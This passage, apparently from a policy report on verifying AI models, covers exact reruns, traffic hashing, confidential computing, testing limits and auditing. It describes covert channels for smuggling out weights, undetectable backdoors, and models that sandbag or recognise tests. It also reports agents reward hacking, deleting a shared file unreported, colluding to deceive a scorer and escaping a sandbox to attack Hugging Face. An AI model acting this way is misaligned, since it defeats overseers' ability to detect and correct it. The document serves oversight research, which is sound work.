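The differences are usually tiny. In models that turn text into lists of numbers, *Signed but Steerable* (2026) found that changing the batch size moved the results by about 10^-7 at 32-bit precision and 10^-4 at 16-bit precision. But a major update to Nvidia's software changed a language model's internal values by 1–5%, according to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026). Even a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

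The inspector therefore has to choose a tolerance. If it is too tight, honest developers will fail. The SciCheck system as a whole rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of model. At the upper rate, an inspectorate that checked 200 honest runs a year would raise about nine false alarms. If the tolerance is too loose, a developer can hide unauthorised changes within it, or send a coded message by choosing between similar words.

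Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that inspectors need not allow for small numerical differences when they check a running model. In Cankaya's experiments, repeated runs almost always matched to the last bit if they used the same weights, software, batch size, type of chip and division of work between chips. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and a developer can record it as one whole number at each step.

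The inspector does not need the same chips as the developer. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips, and it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values compared in one part of a language model. The program is slow, but inspectors need to repeat only a sample of the computation, and Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors would be enough.

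Exact matching can also reveal undeclared requests. If a developer added them to a batch, the rounding in the results for the declared requests would usually change, and the rerun would not match.

This does not yet work for everything. Some software adds partial results in whatever order they arrive, so even runs set up identically give different results. One of the models Cankaya tested had this problem. Such operations are more common in training, which Cankaya did not test. Developers can replace them with repeatable ones, and Cankaya reports that developers of leading models already prefer to, because repeatable training is more stable. Until an inspectorate can require repeatable operations, it will have to allow for some differences in results when it checks training, even if it can require exact matches for finished models.

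### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

An inspector who reruns a recorded answer cannot tell whether a customer received it, because the developer wrote the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting independent evidence where the cables enter and leave the data centre.

Their device would compute a hash of each group of data packets that passed in either direction. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the developer would keep the data. Later, the inspector could pick any hash, and the developer would have to supply the requests and answers that matched it and show in a secure facility that the declared model gives those answers to those requests. A developer that had secretly served customers from another model would fail this check. It could still run a secret project inside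 the building, but would find it hard to get the results out.

In this design, neither side has to trust the other's processors. The fibre that carries the hashes to the inspector passes through a passive splitter, a piece of glass that sends a copy of the light back to the developer. The developer can then confirm that only correct hashes are leaving.

A developer could also hide a message in the arbitrary numbers that packets contain, so the device overwrites them with random numbers that the two sides generate together. The device releases packets on a fixed schedule, which makes it harder to send a message through their timing.

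Nobody has measured what such a system would cost. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a developer with 100,000 AI chips would need about €22.5 million of hard drives to store a year of outgoing traffic, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the developer sends and stores every token in a separate message of about 200 characters. They expect a small team of engineers to take a few months to build a demonstration device. So far they have a software simulation that handles about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other companies and researchers have built similar components that work at full speed.

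The proposal leaves several other tasks to inspectors:

- guarding the building, so that no hidden cable or radio link bypasses the device
- finding data centres that the developer has not declared
- repeating the declared work to see whether it matches the hashes
- deciding whether that work was allowed
- limiting secret messages into the data centre, as opposed to out of it.

Repeating the work is the most urgent of these because of the rounding problem. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even a careful check with a tolerance would let a developer hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity could then leak about 40 megabits per second. At that rate, a developer that controlled all the answers could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact reruns would prevent most of this leakage.

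### A complete system for rivals

Traffic records and exact reruns are the two main parts of a larger plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes the plan, which Cankaya designed for states that distrust each other's companies, chips and software. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks readers to find its mistakes.

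The reruns would take place in an isolated room inside the developer's data centre, so that no confidential data had to leave. The room would contain at least three independent computer systems, one trusted by the developer's side, one by the inspector's side and one by a third party. Each would check the developer's data against the recorded hashes, repeat the computation and apply the agreed rules. One rule might limit developers to running models on an approved list. The list would also cover the software around a model, such as the tools it can use, since these affect what it can do. A result would leave the room only if all the systems agreed, and it might contain only the hashes of suspicious data.

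Repeating the work of a large model takes fast AI chips, which the inspector might not trust. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple computer send the chip the inputs but not the answer the developer claims to have obtained, so a compromised chip would not have that answer to copy.

A mismatch would still not prove cheating. A cosmic ray could have flipped a bit, or the checking software could have mishandled an unusual case. A cheat could also blame a real violation on a malfunction. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to learn which faults are common by testing the system before they depend on it, and to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

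Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the isolated room unnecessary. They let a developer prove mathematically that a model produced a certain output without revealing its weights. These proofs are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. That might be fast enough for a small random sample, but the proofs do not yet reproduce the chips' rounding exactly.

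Many of the parts are ordinary products. Stock exchanges, for example, already use network taps to record their traffic. But nobody has built the complete system, and Cankaya lists basic open questions, including how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

### Trusting the chip

Confidential computing takes the opposite approach and relies on trust in the chip. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts a program's memory with keys the machine's operator never has, and it detects tampering with that memory. It also hashes the software as it loads and signs the hashes with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets a remote inspector who trusts the manufacturer check which software is running in the protected area, or enclave.

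In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried testing a model inside a secure enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the process. Both sides approved the test code before the enclave received the model from Anthropic and the test questions from the Institute. The enclave then ran the test, released the results and shut down. With everyone on a call, this took 28 minutes. Moving files and computing took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time reviewing and approving the computation.

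The pilot used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public dataset as stand-ins. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined says that the trial gave useful feedback but missed the central milestone of protecting both sides' real secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, however, describes the pilot as a test on private data and says that the same approach could be "applied at scale today".

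*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot by Google DeepMind and its partners. The auditing institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model, without seeing its weights. Google did not see AVERI's questions, which covered hazards such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions.

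The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps in the pilot's protections. Some of Google's code remained secret, and AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to confirm what all of it did. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the operating system to check that it matched its published source. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, although Google had supplied the model under test.

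The most important gap for continuity of knowledge is that Trask and colleagues describe no check that Google sent the enclave the same weights it used to serve customers. In principle, a developer could close this gap by also running its public service in enclaves that attest to the same hash. Harack suggests that customers could then know exactly which model they were using. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing an enclave requires below 5%, but their test used a single AI chip, and the largest models need many.

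### Special chips or outside equipment?

The methods differ in what an inspector has to trust. The last column gives an example of how far tests of each have gone.

| Method | What the inspector has to trust | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning training segments | The inspector's own equipment | A model with 100 million weights, which Liu and Sharma used to compare methods |
| Signed training log | A checking program on the developer's computers | A model with 2 billion weights |
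| Confidential computing | The chip's manufacturer and the enclave's software | A commercial model on one AI chip |
| Hashing all traffic | Optical parts and guards at the site | A software simulation |
| Complete low-trust system | Optical parts, guards and the inspector's own computers | None |

Confidential computing is the most developed approach, and it suits a national regulator or auditor dealing with a company. The company gains little from cheating if it first has to break the security of an Nvidia or Intel chip. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

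Cankaya thinks rival states should not try to build an advanced chip that both could trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any components. Cankaya also reports that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

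Outside equipment avoids this problem and can be added to existing data centres. But it needs guards, sensors and repeated physical inspections, which a company might accept from a treaty body but would be unlikely to accept from a private auditor. Harack suggests a compromise in which the developer's hardware produces hashes and both sides oversee a secure, neutral data centre for the checks.

Proofs of training are less developed than checks on running models, whichever equipment inspectors use. Ansari ranks cryptographic proofs of training among the least mature of 20 hardware mechanisms, and Scher and Thiergart estimated that chips able to log their own weights were one to five years away. For the next few years, inspectors will therefore more likely be able to confirm which model is running than how the developer trained it.

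### The right model may still be dangerous

If all of this worked perfectly, an inspector could prove that a developer trained a model on the declared data with the declared code, that an auditor tested that exact model, and that every customer was using it. That would not show that the model was safe. It might have developed dangerous capabilities from ordinary data that the developer declared in full, and nobody can find those capabilities by reading an opaque model's training log. Cankaya accepts this limit. A computer can check whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether it belongs there takes judgement.

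Inspectors measure plutonium before they seal its container, so they know what is inside as long as the seal is intact. A matching hash shows that a model has not changed since it was tested, but inspectors still know only what those tests found, and the model will still have any dangerous capability that the tests missed.

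## What can testing show about a model whose workings are unknown?

Inspectors cannot yet use interpretability to predict a model's behaviour from its weights, so they have to run the model and watch what it does. The best possible result is a long series of tests without a failure, and there are statistical limits to what even that can prove.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. A failure might be an answer that helps a user build a weapon. The model passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, an inspector who accepts a 5% risk of error solves

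(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. That gives np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n clean tests, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the rate were any higher, the tests would have produced at least one failure at least 95% of the time. This is the same formula used for sampling chips, but here the inspector knows the number of checks and solves for the share of bad items.

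| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

Ten thousand tests without a failure still allow for 300,000 failures in a billion uses. That might be tolerable if a failure is a rude answer, but not if it is a working recipe for a nerve agent. A single failure during the tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests.

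These figures assume that someone notices every failure, which is hard when the model is an agent, a system that works through a task by running programs and editing files. Agents sometimes cheat by satisfying a task's automatic checks while violating its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) says that testers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot this cheating, and that both can be unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute treats the cheating rates in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor detects only a fraction q of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(qn). With q at one half, 10,000 tests with no detected failures are still consistent with 600,000 failures in a billion uses. Efroni builds known loopholes into the tasks so that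 a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one.

Even with a perfect monitor, the bound holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

### Tests that differ from real use

The 3/n bound applies to the mix of requests that the inspector tested, but users also make requests that nobody foresaw, and some users will keep trying to make the model fail. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people try to get past models' safeguards. Its public record of test results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, lists 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. A model with that failure rate would usually withstand a single attempt, but an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

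A model's surroundings can change its behaviour too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, using six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An inspector who tested such agents one at a time would have measured a rate close to 2%.

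The effect also outlasted the original task. Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record of teammates' work. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. Tests normally start an agent with no history, but an agent at work may carry over whatever it has read that day.

### Models that recognise tests

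A model might also pass because it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) recounts several early signs of it. During a test of how well it could find information, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus began to reason, without prompting, that it might be in a test. When shown transcripts of alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the later Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly identified them and often understood the tests' exact purpose.

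*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for the same ability inside six models. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe at each model's best layer would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also cites evidence that evaluation awareness grows with model size, so the problem is unlikely to go away by itself.

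A probe can show that a model's internal activity differs between tests and real use, but not that the model acts on the difference. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) provides some evidence on whether models do. The researchers gave an automated auditor the instructions, tool definitions and code from real deployments to make its tests look more like ordinary work. Their score for how well the tests passed as real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring, because models that behaved well only when they recognised a test should have cheated more in the more realistic tests. However, the study covered only reward hacking in coding tasks, and a model might behave differently in a test for biological weapons.

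The bound could be much higher if the model recognises tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten and never fails those, only the remaining tenth provide any information, so 10,000 clean tests prove no more than 1,000 unrecognised tests would. The bound then rises to 3 million failures in a billion uses. If the model recognises every test, a clean record of any length proves nothing about real use. An inspector who looks only at the results cannot tell which of these cases applies.

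### Can investigators tell when a model is holding back?

Tests for dangerous capabilities are especially vulnerable to concealment, because a model can deliberately give wrong answers that look like those of a model without the capability. This concealment is called sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic to see whether investigators could detect it.

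A red team of three or four people prepared five models and trained two, Cedar and Oak, to score below their real ability in ordinary test conditions. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak did so only on a set of hacking exercises. The other three models were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language, to mislead the investigators.

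A blue team of similar size had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It had the weights of all five and, for comparison, a weaker model that it knew to be harmless. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

In a trial with simpler models, the blue team had caught one of two sandbagging models, grown moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three harmless ones. But in the real game it judged only one of five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, fewer than the three it would have got right by calling all five harmless.

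Between them, the blue team's work and the analysis afterwards covered ten methods.

| Access | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar and raised false alarms |
| Outside | Varying the prompts | Unreliable, with false alarms |
| Outside | Having the model write the user's or operator's messages | Unreliable |
| Inside | Probes for deception | Pointed to Cedar, but raised false alarms |
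| Inside | Probes for sandbagging (after the game) | About as useful as deception probes |
| Inside | Adding noise to the weights (after the game) | Weak evidence, with false alarms |
| Inside | Sparse autoencoders (after the game) | Some suspicious features, but no clear verdict |
| Training | Training on one correct answer to the same test | Revealed both, but also raised some harmless models' scores |
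| Training | Training on an answer to a different test | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training | Training the model not to refuse requests | Revealed nothing |

An investigator with outside access sees only a model's inputs and outputs. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. In its report after the first phase, the team described Cedar as "the only model that should be deployed". The team correctly flagged Oak on the hacking exercises, where a change of prompt had raised its score by 8 percentage points. But prompts also raised the scores of harmless models, sometimes by more and sometimes when the prompts had nothing to do with the task. The team never found a principled way to tell the two kinds of increase apart.

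The false alarms were at least as bad as the misses. After the first phase, the blue team put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three harmless models. One of them, Yew, was a copy of the trusted comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The investigators had expected a larger model to do better, so they read its ordinary failures as deliberate. An automated reader of transcripts was suspicious of another harmless model partly because its accuracy was 49.9%, which the reader took for an attempt to appear neither weak nor strong. (The stated probabilities may be exaggerated, since the rules rewarded confident accusations.)

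Access to the models' internals helped somewhat. The blue team had trained classifiers, called deception probes, on each model's internal activity when it made true and false statements. The probes scored Cedar consistently higher than any other model. But they also responded to double negatives, which both Oak and one harmless model used, and the team did not trust them enough to overrule its reading of the transcripts. Later analysis suggested that the probes would have improved the team's verdicts.

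Training was the most effective approach. After the blue team trained Cedar on one correct answer to a test, Cedar's scores on that test rose sharply, and the team became 96% confident that Cedar was sandbagging. The team did not have time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, where training would have raised the score by about 35 points. But the same training also raised one harmless model's score on a science test by 10 points, and the team kept accusing that model of sandbagging.

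Taylor and colleagues conclude that it may be easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. An inspector could have the developer train a model briefly on a task and then measure its ability, without deciding whether it had been holding back. But this training requires correct answers, which may be impossible to supply for open-ended work such as research. Oak also showed that training on other tasks may not remove a narrow case of sandbagging, so the inspector would have to guess which ability the model was hiding.

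Ten models across both games and a single blue team are too few to establish a reliable detection rate. The red team directly trained models to underperform, as a dishonest developer might. Sandbagging that arose by accident might be easier to spot, for instance because the model would have to reason about it in writing, or harder to remove, if the model resisted the training.

### Searching for a hidden objective

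In an earlier game at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues (2025) asked investigators to find a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. The search was open-ended, with no list of tests on which the model might be holding back. Taylor and colleagues note that this game, unlike theirs, did not include harmless models designed to mislead the investigators, so it provides less evidence about false alarms.

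AI agents have since repeated the exercise. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and often stuck to an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Ten independent attempts at 13% each would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but an inspector would still have to tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

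*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of the same skill. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or excessive deference to the user, and does not disclose it when asked. The most useful tools for the study's automated investigator were other AI models that wrote a wide variety of prompts for the model being tested.

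That seems to conflict with the British game, where varying the prompts misled the blue team, but the difference is probably due to what the investigators were looking for. The right question can reveal a secret loyalty, whereas a model that hides an ability gives wrong answers that look like ordinary mistakes. Success in *AuditBench* also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, and the behaviours were harder to find in models better trained not to confess. An inspector cannot choose how a dishonest developer hides something, so a good average on a benchmark may overstate the chance of catching that developer.

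### Planted flaws that no feasible test can find

A dishonest developer could in theory plant a flaw in a model that nobody can feasibly detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate, but it has a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount.

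They proved two versions of this result, which protect the backdoor against inspectors with different access.

One version works for any model and hides the backdoor from an inspector who can only run the model. It uses a digital signature, a code that is easy to check but infeasible to forge without the key. Even an inspector who could query both the clean model and the altered one could not find an input on which they differed. The 3/n bound still holds for such a model, because its failure rate in ordinary use is close to zero, but the holder of the key can make it fail at will.

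The other version hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. No efficient program can then tell the model from one trained honestly.

Both proofs depend on widely used but unproven assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve. The version based on signatures assumes that its signature scheme is secure. The version that withstands full access relies on the difficulty of problems such as finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) or a hidden cluster in a random network. This second version also covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer, so it does not prove that a developer could hide a flaw the same way in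 a modern language model.

A newer result limits what outsiders can do. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can affect a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. From those labels, the model has to learn the attacker's hidden rule for which inputs trigger the bad behaviour. If training can learn the rule from a certain number of examples, a defender with the same number can repeat the training and learn it too, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

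This defense helps a developer that fears sabotage much more than it helps an inspector who distrusts the developer. The defender needs the weights and inputs already known to trigger the backdoor, which an inspector with no particular suspicion would not have. A dishonest developer can also tamper with more than the labels, because it controls the weights and the random numbers, which Goldwasser and colleagues used to plant their backdoors.

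Some proposed defences do not require anyone to detect the backdoor. An inspector could supply the random numbers for training and check that the trainer used them, perhaps by rerunning parts of it. That works best if the trainer only provides computing power, and is much harder if the trainer also decides how to train the model, as AI developers do. Adding random noise to each input can also disable a backdoor, but only if the inspector knows roughly how large a change triggers it. A little further training may not help, because the signature backdoor can survive it.

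### Giving every model the same tests

Tests are more informative when they compare models, because an inspector can rank two models without knowing exactly how often either will fail in real use. For example, Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, compares models on 17 sets of tests. The company keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

One set of tests measures reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the set has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

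| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between 4.1% and 50.9% is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are less certain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon may be due to chance. An inspector could use such a table to decide which developers to examine first, or to check whether a new version is worse than the last.

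The percentages are not forecasts of how often these agents will cheat at work. If a model never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios, and repeating a scenario added little new information, the inspector would in effect have 25 clean tests, and the model's true rate of cheating could still be as high as 11%. That figure also assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of real tasks and that the model didn't recognise them as tests.

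A good score also applies only to the hazard that the test measured. Some of Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions in the material an agent reads, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had the best scores on the cheating tests. A table like this does not predict what large groups of agents will do, either. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents taking part in the test also broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

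The tracker's independence is also limited. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Why measuring plutonium is easier

The hardest part for nuclear inspectors is usually finding the right place to look, as the unlisted buildings at Tuwaitha showed. Once they have the right container, they can measure its contents. Plutonium gives off the same characteristic radiation whether or not an inspector is present. Inspectors know roughly how large their instruments' errors are, and they can send a sample to a laboratory if they doubt a reading. They can also calculate the probability of detecting a theft, which may be below 100%, especially if the thief takes only a little.

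With opaque models, the inspector's position is reversed, and identification is the weak factor in the detection probability. The blue team in the British game could examine every model, so its selection probability was 100%, but in each phase it caught only one of the two models that were sandbagging. More visits or a larger sample would not have helped. Nobody yet knows how to estimate the probability of identification reliably.

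False alarms make the problem worse, because most models an inspector examines will probably be harmless. Suppose 10 models out of 200 hide a dangerous ability, and a test catches half of them but wrongly flags one in ten harmless models. The inspector would accuse 24 developers, 19 of them innocent. The blue team had a higher rate of false alarms, wrongly flagging two of the three harmless models even after it could train them.

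## How much can inspectors see without exposing secrets?

An inspector who could read every file and question every employee would miss fewer violations and accuse fewer innocent developers. Few developers or governments would agree to such access, because the evidence that proves compliance is often what a competitor most wants.

### Why rivals withhold access

Two political scientists, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, asked in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why rivals go on buying weapons when agreed limits would cost both of them less. They blame the monitoring. It has to make a state's weapons visible enough to reassure the other side, but it can also show the other side where the state is weak. An agreement is possible only if

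transparency needed for assurance ≤ transparency that is safe to give

A list of missile bases lets a rival count the missiles but also shows it where to bomb first. Coe and Vaynman found evidence that this trade-off undermined arms control in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

Daley applies their argument to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. A joint secretariat would receive tamper-evident records of chip use and ask for a closer look if something seemed wrong. Each side would have warning of what the other was training, but the agreement would not cap that training.

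Daley mainly argues that, in AI, easing one verification problem can worsen another. Giving inspectors more assurance exposes valuable information, while limiting that exposure leaves some uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis helps inspectors find violations in the records, but also helps them infer things the records were never meant to show.

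Frequent power readings, for example, make it harder to disguise a training run, but they may also reveal how efficient the developer's software is or how often its runs crash. The exposure can grow after the inspection ends, because a rival that kept the readings can analyse them again in two years with a better program.

Daley's argument concerns an agreement that does not exist, and it assumes that both sides want to reduce surprise. A country that expected a permanent advantage from a secret lead would have little reason to sign. Hashes and confidential computing also weaken the argument somewhat, since they can confirm one agreed fact and reveal almost nothing else. But both sides have to agree on the question beforehand. This works for a question like "Did this run use less than 10^25 FLOP?" but not for "Is there anything dangerous about this model?", which an inspector of an opaque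 model often needs to ask.

### How nuclear and chemical inspectors manage access

Nuclear and chemical inspectors deal with the trade-off through managed access, which means inspecting under agreed limits that protect the host's secrets. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for these limits to stop weapons-related knowledge from spreading, meet safety or security requirements, or protect commercial information. The limits must still allow the IAEA to give credible assurance that the place holds no undeclared nuclear material.

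The Chemical Weapons Convention goes into more detail. During a challenge inspection, the host may:

- remove sensitive papers and log off computers
- cover displays and equipment
- restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present
- have inspectors choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering them all
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

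A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in some other way.

Inspectors can sometimes check compliance without entering a facility. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years. They watched every truck that left to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile, and Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah in the same way. Recording the network traffic that leaves a data centre follows the same principle.

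Several of these techniques would suit an AI company. Inspectors could pick log files at random, or a single inspector could read a sensitive document on site. The chemical test is much harder to copy. A factory can keep its recipes secret while an instrument tests for sarin, because chemists know exactly which molecule to look for. Nobody has an equivalent list of dangerous features inside a model, so an inspector can't be sure that what the company withholds is irrelevant.

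### Four levels of assurance

Outsiders' confidence in an audit's result should depend on how much access the auditors had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much an audit of a leading developer can establish.

| Level | Evidence | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information that the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Best current practice, recommended for all leading developers |
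| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Company-wide risks, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence that would stand up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor | No significant deception | Not yet feasible |

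The evidence may include a model's internals, records of its training, the division of compute between projects, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. The developer might show sensitive items to only some of the auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material too sensitive for any auditor to read.

Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and trials to change that. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to establish, without relying on the company's word, that no undeclared model exists, that the tested model is the one in use, and that it did not hide its abilities during the tests. Nobody has built a complete system for confirming that the tested model is the one in use, and the British sandbagging game showed that methods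 for detecting hidden abilities are still unreliable. AAL-4 would also provide more assurance than the IAEA does, since the agency's best finding is that it has seen no indication of a violation.

An audit can go out of date within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. The paper therefore recommends that every finding state the conditions under which it holds, and lapse automatically when they no longer do. Its many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work, so some of them have a professional interest in seeing it expand. (Not every co-author endorses every claim.)

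### Evaluators who work inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company that built it long before its release. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model does not cover.

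In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had received "employee-like access". Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says it uses evaluators because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

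A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors, including Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports |
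| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then the monitoring of its agents | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Findings as the work goes on, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

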